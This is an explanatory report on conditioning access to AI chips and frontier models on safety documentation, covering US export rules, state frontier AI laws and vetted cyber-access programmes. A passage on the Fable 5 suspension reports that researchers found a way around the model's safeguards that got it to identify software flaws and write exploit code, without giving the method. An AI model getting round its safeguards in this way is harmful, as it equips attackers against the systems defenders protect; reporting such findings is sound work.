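# Conditioning access to AI compute or models on safety documentation and prescribed processes

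## What an access condition is and who can set one

An access condition is something a customer must show, do or agree to in order to get or keep access to a supplier's product. A pharmacist who asks for a prescription is applying one. In artificial intelligence (AI), the products are mainly finished models and the computing power developers need to build them. Both come from fairly few suppliers, so the conditions those suppliers set at the point of sale could reach many customers. Some proposals would use this to promote safety by requiring customers to give the supplier a written account of their project's risks, or to consult particular people, before getting access. Whether that is a good idea depends largely on whether suppliers can tell true answers from false ones, and on whether having to answer changes what customers do.

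### Compute, models and weights

Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Companies can buy these chips, but many rent them from a compute provider, usually a cloud company, which keeps the machines in its own data centres. Customers send their work there over the internet and pay for the time. National research facilities offer academics a similar service, but they allocate machine time rather than sell it.

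To train a model, a developer feeds it data and repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. The file of weights is in effect the model, since anyone who has it and enough compute can run it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose models that take large amounts of data and compute to produce and can power many applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models, but lawmakers have needed a criterion that is easier to measure than capability. California's Senate Bill 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The European Union (EU) sets its threshold at a tenth of that. Mondaq's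 *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models exceed the American threshold, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

A model provider is a developer that lets others use its model while keeping the weights. Customers use the model through an app or a programming interface, which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers and receive the model's answers. Because every request passes through those servers, the provider can log requests, limit them, or close the customer's account, which stops the customer's product from working. A compute provider can similarly stop a customer's training run by ending the rental.

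Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and can then no longer withhold access to the model. The developer can delete the original file or rewrite the licence, but the copies on other people's machines keep working. Under the EU's code of practice for AI developers, the commitment to guard a model's weights against theft lasts only until the developer releases them for download or securely deletes them. A licence can still contain conditions, but the developer would have to go to court to enforce them. A large model needs many chips to run even when the weights are free, so whoever rents out those chips still has some control over its use.

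### Who controls what

A chip exporter, the company that makes or ships the chips, controls delivery. It loses most of its leverage after the sale, though chips can't be copied as weights can, and a customer who wants the next generation has to come back. A compute provider controls ongoing use and knows who pays and how many chips they occupy. A model provider can control individual requests and limit some abilities to certain customers, as OpenAI does with cybersecurity work for users it has vetted. Research funders control money and sometimes machine time. They can withhold a grant until a project has gone through a review, as Stanford University has done with some of its AI funding.

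Governments that own or fund computing facilities can set access conditions like any other supplier. SB 53 creates a consortium to plan one such facility, a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Governments can also set conditions on other suppliers' sales, as the United States did in 2026 by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

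A customer who finds one supplier's conditions too burdensome can look for a supplier with lighter ones, or download an open-weight model without asking anyone's permission. This limits what any supplier can achieve alone, and it is one reason some people would rather have governments set the conditions for everyone.

### Five kinds of condition

Larch, an invented company that designs enzymes for detergents, wants to rent four thousand chips to train a model of how proteins behave. The model might also help someone design a toxin. The cloud company could ask Larch for quite different things.

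| Kind of condition | What Larch would have to provide |
|---|---|
| Identity | Its company registration and the names of its owners |
| Attestation of use | A director's signed statement that Larch will not train the model to design toxins, with loss of the account if that proves false |
| Safety documentation | A written assessment of how someone could misuse the model, which tests Larch has run and which safeguards it has |
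| Process | Proof that three outside biosecurity specialists reviewed the plan before training began |
| Measured result | A test report showing that the finished model fails at least 95 of 100 toxin-design tasks |

Real conditions mix these. A know-your-customer check, familiar from banking, usually covers both identity and intended use. An attestation requires only a signature from Larch, and its force depends entirely on what happens if the statement is false.

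A process requirement prescribes a procedure and leaves the outcome open. Larch meets it by holding the review, even if it then goes ahead against the advice of all three specialists, unless the supplier also requires their approval. If the supplier requires a measured result instead, it need not care how Larch achieves it, but it needs a test that tracks the danger, and no such test exists for many of the risks people worry about. Bommasani and colleagues give the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation as a reason to interpret "evidence" broadly in AI policy. That lack is also a reason suppliers and legislators turn to documents and procedures, which they can at least specify.

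### Conditions and legal duties

An access condition applies only to those who want the product, and the sanction for not meeting it is being refused the product. Regulation of AI developers can require paperwork that looks the same, but it applies whether or not anyone buys anything. For example, a large developer that trains a frontier model on its own chips has no cloud company to satisfy, but it must still produce the documents that California's SB 53 requires, and the state can seek a penalty if it does not.

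New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act sets a borderline access condition. The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file that names its owners and contacts. That amounts to an identity condition on entering a market. However, the specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million, and the developer's model keeps running in the meantime. The European Commission has stronger powers. According to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, they include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and requests that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

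The RAISE Act also leaves a gap that an access condition might fill. It exempts accredited New York universities engaged in academic research, and it exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides shared computing to the state's research institutions. Any requirement for researchers there to document a project's risks would have to come from another source, most obviously the facility or the funder.

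One provision of SB 53 deals directly with access conditions. A developer must include any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on a model's use in the report it publishes with each new frontier model. The law lets the developer decide what those conditions are.

### The safety documents that developers already write

A supplier that wanted safety documentation from a large AI developer could ask for kinds of document that already exist, such as a safety framework or a system card. A safety framework is a company-wide policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, what level would count as alarming, and what the company will do if a model reaches that level. A system card, or model card, describes the developer's tests of a single model and their results.

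The research group METR proposed frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares those of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. All twelve cover safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight give conditions for halting development. The policies also address different risks. OpenAI commits to holding back any model that reaches its "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, whereas Cohere's framework covers risks such as malware, discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

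SB 53 made both types of document mandatory. A large frontier developer, meaning one whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, from risk thresholds to the security of unreleased weights. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, when it releases a new frontier model. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services an unpublished summary, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models.

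New York's law follows the same plan as California's. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, highlight that New York requires a more detailed framework and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* adds that a new centre at Binghamton University will help the state review the frameworks. Illinois passed a third such law in July 2026, which National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes as the first state law to require a yearly independent audit of developers' safety practices.

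In Europe the AI Act sets the legal duties, and the code of practice sets out one voluntary way to meet them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign and, as Kodama and Chen explain, has to demonstrate compliance by other means. The code's safety chapter calls for two documents, a Framework and a Model Report, which AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* compares to the safety policies and model cards that companies already had. In the Framework, according to Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company must justify its risk tiers, estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far, and name who is responsible for what. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*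 (2025) emphasises that the Model Report must reach the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, before the model goes on the market.

California's framework is public, but the developer may redact trade secrets and security details. The EU's Framework goes to the AI Office unredacted. A cloud company that wanted to see a customer's safety policy could therefore read the Californian version online, but would have to ask the customer for the unredacted EU version.

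In December 2026 the Californian and European rules are in force, and those of New York and Illinois are not. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The EU duties have bound developers of the most advanced models since 2 August 2025, but enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the registration portal is already open. Illinois's requirement for disclosure statements and its ban on false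 statements take effect on the same day as the RAISE Act, and its requirements for frameworks, transparency reports and audits follow in January 2028. OpenAI already released a Frontier Governance Framework in 2026, which it designed to fit all three state laws, according to Mondaq.

All four regimes put the duty on the developer, and none requires a cloud company to read a safety framework before renting out chips.

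### Formal and substantive compliance

Suppose a model provider opens its strongest chemistry model only to customers who file a risk statement under twelve headings. Alder, an invented company, sells a laboratory assistant with a feature that suggests ways to make compounds nobody has checked for toxicity. Alder fills in all twelve headings honestly, mentions the feature, gets access and launches the product as planned. Birch, a competitor with the same product, files an identical statement. Its engineers had never had to write down the feature's dangers before, and a week later they remove the feature.

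Alder complied formally by producing the required document. Birch did too, but it also complied substantively by changing its conduct in the way the provider intended. The two statements are identical, so the provider cannot tell from them which company changed its conduct.

Legislators have partly recognized this problem. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish, implement and comply with its framework, and Kodama and Chen note that breaking it risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Signatories of the EU code must review their frameworks at least once a year, and Samwald and colleagues distinguish whether the framework is adequate to the risks from whether the company has adhered to it. This distinction matters because a company can adhere perfectly to a framework that requires very little. SB 53 prescribes the subjects a framework must cover but leaves the thresholds and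 safeguards to the company, so a developer that makes many precise promises has more of them to break than one that stays vague. The EU review does cover adequacy, but the company conducts it itself, and there is an outside check only if the AI Office looks into the matter.

A third invented company, Cedar, makes the difference harder to measure. Cedar never had the dangerous feature, so it files an accurate statement and rightly changes nothing. Anyone who checked only for altered products would group Cedar with Alder. To find out whether a condition works, one has to know what customers would have done without it, and completed statements, however thorough, don't contain that information.

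## Conditions on chips and cloud computing in 2026

The US government sets the most detailed condition on access to compute in 2026, which is based on customers' nationality. Since 19 November, a company that sells advanced chips to a data centre abroad has had to find out who rents computing power there. If companies based in China or certain other countries rent more than a set amount, the sale needs a licence. The seller, the data centre and its customers don't have to report what safety tests a customer has run.

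### Why the United States began to control rented chips

American export controls already required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China, or to a Chinese company anywhere else. But a Chinese company could rent time on chips in someone else's data centre. As demand for the chips fell in China, it rose in neighbouring countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the ten largest importers.

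The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, responded with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comment period ends. According to the agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the agency to issue it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this unusual attribution as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. Comments close on 19 January 2027, so the details could still change.

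### The threshold of 12 million

The new section 744.24 of the export regulations applies to advanced chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that these items will go to a foreign data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

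TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate. The basic step in AI computing is a multiply-accumulate, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. That counts as two operations. To get a chip's TPP, one takes the peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions, doubles it, and multiplies by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 989.5 trillion of these steps a second on 8-bit numbers:

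2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

With 16-bit numbers the H100 does half as many steps, each on numbers twice as long, so its score stays the same. At 15,832 TPP per chip and a threshold of 12 million, a data centre could rent 757 H100s to restricted companies and stay below the threshold, at 11,984,824 TPP. One more chip would take the total to 12,000,656. Fewer chips are needed to reach the limit if they are newer models, as figures from National Law Review show.

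| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

A cluster of 758 H100s is small by the standards of frontier AI. Even running continuously at peak 8-bit speed, it would need just over two years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training compute above which a model counts as a frontier model under California's SB 53. Real training runs never reach peak speed, so they would take longer. The threshold therefore covers customers far smaller than a frontier developer, as well as customers who only want to run a finished model.

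The threshold depends on how much of a data centre restricted companies can use, not on its total size. An operator with 50,000 H100s can rent 700 of them to Chinese customers without crossing the threshold, while an operator with 800 crosses it by renting them all to such customers. The agency adds up access across data centres that share work over a network, so splitting the chips between such sites does not keep an operator below the threshold.

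Suppose Larch, the detergent company, rents four thousand H100s in Norway for its protein model. Those chips total about 63 million TPP, more than five times the threshold. Whoever supplies them to the data centre needs a licence if Larch's parent company is in Shanghai, but needs none under this section if the parent is in Rotterdam and Larch isn't doing the work for a restricted company. This is true however easily the model could help someone design a toxin.

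### What a supplier has to find out

A condition that depends on what the supplier knows gives the supplier a reason not to ask. The rule deals with this in two ways. First, Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" in the export regulations includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can have knowledge even if the customer admits nothing. Second, a supplier that wants to show it lacked knowledge must be able to produce records.

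The supplier must first get information from the foreign data centre about the centre's know-your-customer checks, which must cover whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any of the centre's customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), this goes beyond the usual check of who the parent company is, since a company can control another without owning most of it. The agency wants to stop customers from avoiding the rule by spinning off a subsidiary or rearranging their shareholdings.

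If the data centre won't or can't answer, the supplier has to treat that as a warning sign. If the supplier goes ahead without resolving the problem, the agency presumes that the supplier knew of a restricted use. A data centre that doesn't answer therefore won't get the chips, or the supplier will at least have to apply for a licence. Most of the conditions in this field have weaker consequences for a customer who leaves a question unanswered.

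Screening the names on the rental contracts isn't enough either. If a Singaporean company rents the chips and uses them to train a model for a Chinese company, the agency counts that as indirect access. It also counts cases where a customer supplies finished models to a restricted company. WilmerHale observes that suppliers will therefore have to look into much more distant customers. The chip seller is supposed to know about its customer's customer, and sometimes about who that customer is working for.

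The duty continues after delivery. A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will require one. If the data centre starts renting more than the threshold to restricted companies, its owner or operator must get permission, even if it had no part in importing the chips. National Law Review (2026) advises suppliers to check whether their procedures can detect such changes, because a check on the day of sale would miss them.

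There is one exception that depends on how the customer uses the computing power. A data centre can serve restricted companies without a licence if the supplier reports the arrangement to the agency and the companies use the computing power only for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to rank products or posts. The exception does not cover systems that generate text, images or software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the exception on the ground that recommender systems do not pose the same national security threat. So the agency distinguishes between uses, but it doesn't ask whether the customer has tested a model or what the customer would do if a test went badly.

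These records concern ownership and control, with a little about use, so they are mostly identity conditions in the terms of the earlier table. They are easier to specify than safety documentation because "more than half the shares" has a definite meaning, which "adequate safeguards" often lacks. However, a customer with complete records may still be reckless.

### The 90-day deadline and doubts about the agency's power

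Some foreign data centres were already renting large amounts of compute to restricted companies when the rule came out. They have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they face what the agency calls "future export restrictions", which presumably means trouble buying the next generation of chips.

The deadline applies to centres that provide a "significant" volume of compute. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the agency does not define "significant" here, though 12 million TPP is a reasonable guess. The agency will decide applications case by case, but Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that the agency hasn't said which factors it will consider, or what happens to an operator that applies in time and is still waiting for a decision on day 91.

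A more basic question is whether the agency may regulate this at all. It advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network fell outside the export regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Its reasoning was that the cloud company keeps the machine and so sends the customer no goods, software or technology, which means nothing is exported.

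The agency itself seemed to think it needed a new law. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud access. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026).

The bill has not become law, and WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether the agency has the authority for every part of its rule. The agency responds that it is controlling the chips. When a data centre starts serving restricted companies above the threshold, the chips' end use changes, and the agency treats that change as a transfer that needs a licence. This argument seems more convincing for a new sale than for chips that have been in the same building for years.

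The agency also maintains that a 2023 rule already imposed part of the restriction by requiring a licence for chips exported to a data centre where a restricted company used more than half of the computing power. It invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable. If a court agreed that computing as a service lies outside the statute, the government would also struggle to use that statute to demand safety documents from cloud customers.

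### The rule that tied chips to security

An earlier American rule came closer to setting conditions on how customers behave. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with some exceptions. Companies based in the United States or 18 favoured countries and territories, such as Japan and Germany, could generally receive chips in those places after certifying that they met certain requirements. One requirement was a promise not to rent companies based elsewhere enough compute to train the most advanced models.

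Most other countries got a fixed allocation of chips for 2025 to 2027. A company there could get far more by becoming a "validated end user", which meant agreeing to "concrete, verifiable, and robust security measures". Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s, were exempt.

Security here meant keeping chips and model weights away from thieves and smugglers. A developer could guard its weights well and still release a model that helps people make weapons. But the agency hoped that slowing the spread of the largest clusters would leave time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards.

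Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, but the agency announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed it. The AI Diffusion Rule is therefore a useful example of how to write a security condition, but it provides no evidence about the effects of such a condition.

Some conditions of this kind remain in licences for chip sales to China itself. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency reviews certain sales case by case. Among other conditions, the recipient must have rigorous know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau also can't exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers for use in the United States.

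### Renting from an American cloud company

The November rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. Its text therefore does not apply to a Chinese company that rents from a data centre in Virginia, as National Law Review explains.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when one of them trains a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity. The rule still appears to be only a proposal. Under it, the government would learn who was training such a model, but the customer would not have to assess the model's risks. Some academics have proposed customer checks that go further.

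No standard cloud contract is known to require customers to submit safety documentation before they rent chips. The large cloud companies have acceptable-use policies, which forbid activities such as attacking other people's computers. Customers accept these policies when they open an account, which is closer to an attestation than to a safety review, and the company can suspend accounts that violate them.

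Large customers negotiate their own contracts, which the public rarely sees. In May 2026, Elon Musk said that SpaceX had the right to reclaim compute it was renting to Anthropic, but it is unclear whether the contract contains that right. The arrangement was a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice, so if SpaceX can give that notice freely, it could take its chips back within about three months anyway. A separate right to reclaim them would matter mainly if it let SpaceX do so sooner.

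If the contract has no such clause, Musk's statement isn't binding, though a customer hoping to renew might still heed it. A broad right to reclaim compute depends on the judgement of whoever holds it, unlike a list of required documents, which a customer can complete. Critics of leaving these decisions to one owner object to this reliance on the owner's judgement.

### Public and academic machines

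Public facilities use applications mostly to ration scarce machine time, though they might be a natural place to try safety conditions because they already choose between applicants. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computers from federal agencies and companies, has asked applicants for a few pages on the research, the resources it needs and the team's readiness to use them. The UK's AI Research Resource, which includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, also allocates time through competitive calls.

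In the EU, the public body EuroHPC owns supercomputers and supports AI Factories, centres that offer researchers and start-ups machine time and technical help. None of these three programmes is known to require anything like a frontier developer's safety framework. The closest widespread European practice is the ethics self-assessment in Horizon Europe, the EU's main research funding programme. Applicants check a list of possible issues, including ones about AI, and explain how they will handle those that apply.

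Stanford has gone further with some of its AI research grants by requiring researchers to write a statement of their project's risks to society, which a panel reviews before the university releases the money. It is less clear whether Stanford requires the same for cloud credits, which are vouchers for time on a commercial provider's machines. Nothing technical prevents it, since a university can withhold a voucher as easily as a grant.

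## Conditions on access to frontier models in 2026

Model providers ask customers more about intended use than cloud companies do, at least when the customer wants a model's strongest cybersecurity abilities. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software could help the hospital fix them or help an extortionist exploit them. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore reserve these abilities for customers they have vetted. Since June 2026, the US government has also influenced which customers get access, using criteria it has not published.

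### What a vetted OpenAI customer gets

OpenAI runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Its application form now carries the name Daybreak, which OpenAI also uses for its security products. In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first members, including Bank of America, Cloudflare and Nvidia. It also stated the programme's principle that defenders should get advanced abilities widely but "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools*, OpenAI unveiled Daybreak in May and split it into two tiers in August.

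Anyone can ask OpenAI's main models to check code for flaws, but the models refuse requests that look too much like preparation for an attack. Approved customers get fewer refusals, under two tiers of access. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, covers work such as analysing malware and checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red covers advanced security testing and vulnerability research, and includes specialised cyber models. Individuals can't apply for Red, and one of its models, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval.

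What each tier does also depends on the model. OpenAI says that Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. The controls are off by default, so approval has no effect until an administrator turns them on for particular staff or projects.

### The form and the addendum

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* form asks who the organisation is, who is submitting the request, what dealings the organisation already has with OpenAI, and how it plans to use the access. Applicants must also be willing to give more information before and after they get access. After submitting the form, they must pass a government ID check and supply basic facts about the business.

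Applicants also accept a contract called the participant addendum. OpenAI's *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Malay version of the application page, contains the addendum in English as it stood in August 2026. Suppose Rowan, an invented water company, applies so it can look for flaws in the software that controls its pumps.

Rowan warrants that its answers are "true and correct in all respects". The person who signs for Rowan declares only that the answers are accurate to the best of his or her knowledge after reasonable inquiry. An honest mistake might therefore put Rowan in breach even if the signatory's declaration was true. The addendum also requires Rowan to report material changes, but it then treats a failure to report any change in the answers as a material breach, so Rowan would be safest reporting every change.

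Rowan's staff may use the model only for legitimate, defensive and authorised security work. They may study malware or stage an attack on Rowan's own pumps, but they may not steal passwords or break into another company's network without its permission. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* also rules out security services for outside customers, even with their permission. To sell security tests to neighbouring water companies, Rowan would need to join a separate partner programme, through which OpenAI lets approved companies build its cyber models into products and services.

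Rowan is responsible for everything anyone does with its approved accounts and keys. It can't share them with third parties, or resell the model's capabilities without OpenAI's written consent, and it must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects unauthorised use. If an employee used Rowan's account to break into a bank, and the bank won damages from OpenAI, Rowan would have to cover the damages and reasonable legal fees. The limits on a customer's liability in OpenAI's ordinary agreement don't apply to this indemnity. Government bodies that can't legally accept the clause are exempt. An indemnity is worth little if the customer has no money or doesn't exist, which is one reason to check customers' identities before granting access.

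The broadest clause lets OpenAI take any action it thinks necessary, "in its sole discretion", to protect its services or its business. OpenAI can suspend or end Rowan's access without a refund, demand more documents or assurances, or add new requirements. It could ask Rowan for a full safety assessment next month without renegotiating. The addendum doesn't oblige OpenAI to ask for an assessment, to give reasons for a suspension, or to hear Rowan's side first.

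These terms also bind customers who buy access through Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers Amazon's cloud customers models from several developers. If Rowan bought access there, the addendum would attach to a different general agreement, but Rowan would still need OpenAI's approval. A customer OpenAI has refused therefore can't get the same restricted model through Amazon.

OpenAI says in the form that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse. It argues that, combined with its other safeguards, they reduce the risk enough to let more defenders use the riskier abilities.

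### How OpenAI decides

After a company submits the form, the identity-verification firm Persona emails the company's contact to carry out a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate version of a know-your-customer check. OpenAI then does its own assessment of eligibility and suitability, considering the applicant's identity, risk, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A purchase doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI publishes these factors but not how it weighs them or how much evidence is enough.

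Individual applicants must be adults with a paid plan and protect their accounts with a physical security key. Organisations with Red need single sign-on, which lets an employer control staff logins centrally. GPT-6 Cyber normally accepts requests only from internet addresses the customer has registered. These requirements make it harder for a thief to use an approved customer's account, but they do not stop an approved customer who has lied.

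In terms of the five kinds in the earlier table, Daybreak combines an identity condition with an attestation of use and some rules on account security. OpenAI's published requirements don't include a written risk assessment or a review by outside specialists. Rowan could meet all the published requirements without considering how its own staff might misuse the model.

Rejected applicants have little recourse, though some can attempt verification again. OpenAI tells them that its support staff can't override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI also found a technical fault in its verification process, withdrew access from the affected individual accounts, apologised, and told the users to reapply under the current requirements, without promising approval. It didn't say how many people this affected.

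By early September 2026, thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published how many organisations applied, how many it refused, how many later lost access, or how many it caught misusing the models. The approval rate cannot be calculated without the number of applicants. OpenAI also has reasons to want more users. It has committed $1 billion in credit for its own products to help defenders of water systems, power grids, community banks and similar organisations use Daybreak, and it aims for them to spend the credit within six months. Many of these organisations have few security staff, so a long application form could keep out some of the applicants OpenAI most wants.

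After OpenAI approves a customer's application, its systems can still block, slow or reroute requests that look dangerous, and the model may decline to help.

### Anthropic's Mythos partners

Anthropic has been more selective and has published less about how it chooses who gets access. In April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, a programme to give selected partners its Mythos model so that they could strengthen their defences before the technology became widely available. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*.

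A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Like OpenAI, Anthropic uses vetting to decide who gets a model that refuses less. But Glasswing has no known public application form or list of criteria, so outsiders can't tell whether its partners had to show more than Daybreak's customers do. Anthropic also doesn't appear to have published figures on refusals or misuse.

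Even less is public about vetted access in biology. Anthropic said in 2025 that it could exempt some vetted customers from the filters that block dangerous biology questions, since some legitimate research closely resembles weapons work. The documentation required of those customers is not public.

### Executive Order 14409

The US government first became involved by testing models. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements and renegotiated them, so all five major American developers were taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

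On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which requires federal agencies to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and work with the government to select the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

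Under the order, the 30-day period comes before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer than 30 days. News reports often describe the period as a review before public release. TechTarget mentions reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days.

The order also states that nothing in the order's section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. But Trevor Horwitz, security chief of a compliance firm, told TechTarget that participation could become an unofficial requirement because customers may come to expect it.

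### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order, Anthropic received a mandatory government directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the directive relied on export controls, which also govern advanced chips, and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it.

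The government had made access conditional on users' nationality. Anthropic had no reliable way to check this in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later tested other models and found that much weaker ones could produce the same demonstration.

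Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but some outsiders agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research. He found no risks beyond those of other public models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

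Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, and to set aside computing power for government tests.

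Losing access to its market changed Anthropic's behavior within three weeks. It is less clear that the change made anyone safer, since Anthropic maintains that the technique only unlocked routine defensive work.

### Twenty customers and an unpublished framework

OpenAI met a similar demand before it released its next model. On 26 June it announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would at first go only to about 20 customers, whom it didn't name. The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times says the Trump administration approved them. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that their participation "has been shared with the government". Approval would mean that officials could turn a customer down, whereas OpenAI's wording implies only that they had seen the list.

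OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default, and the restriction on Sol was temporary. By late November, OpenAI's help pages listed Sol among its earlier mainline models, with standard safeguards for customers without Daybreak approval.

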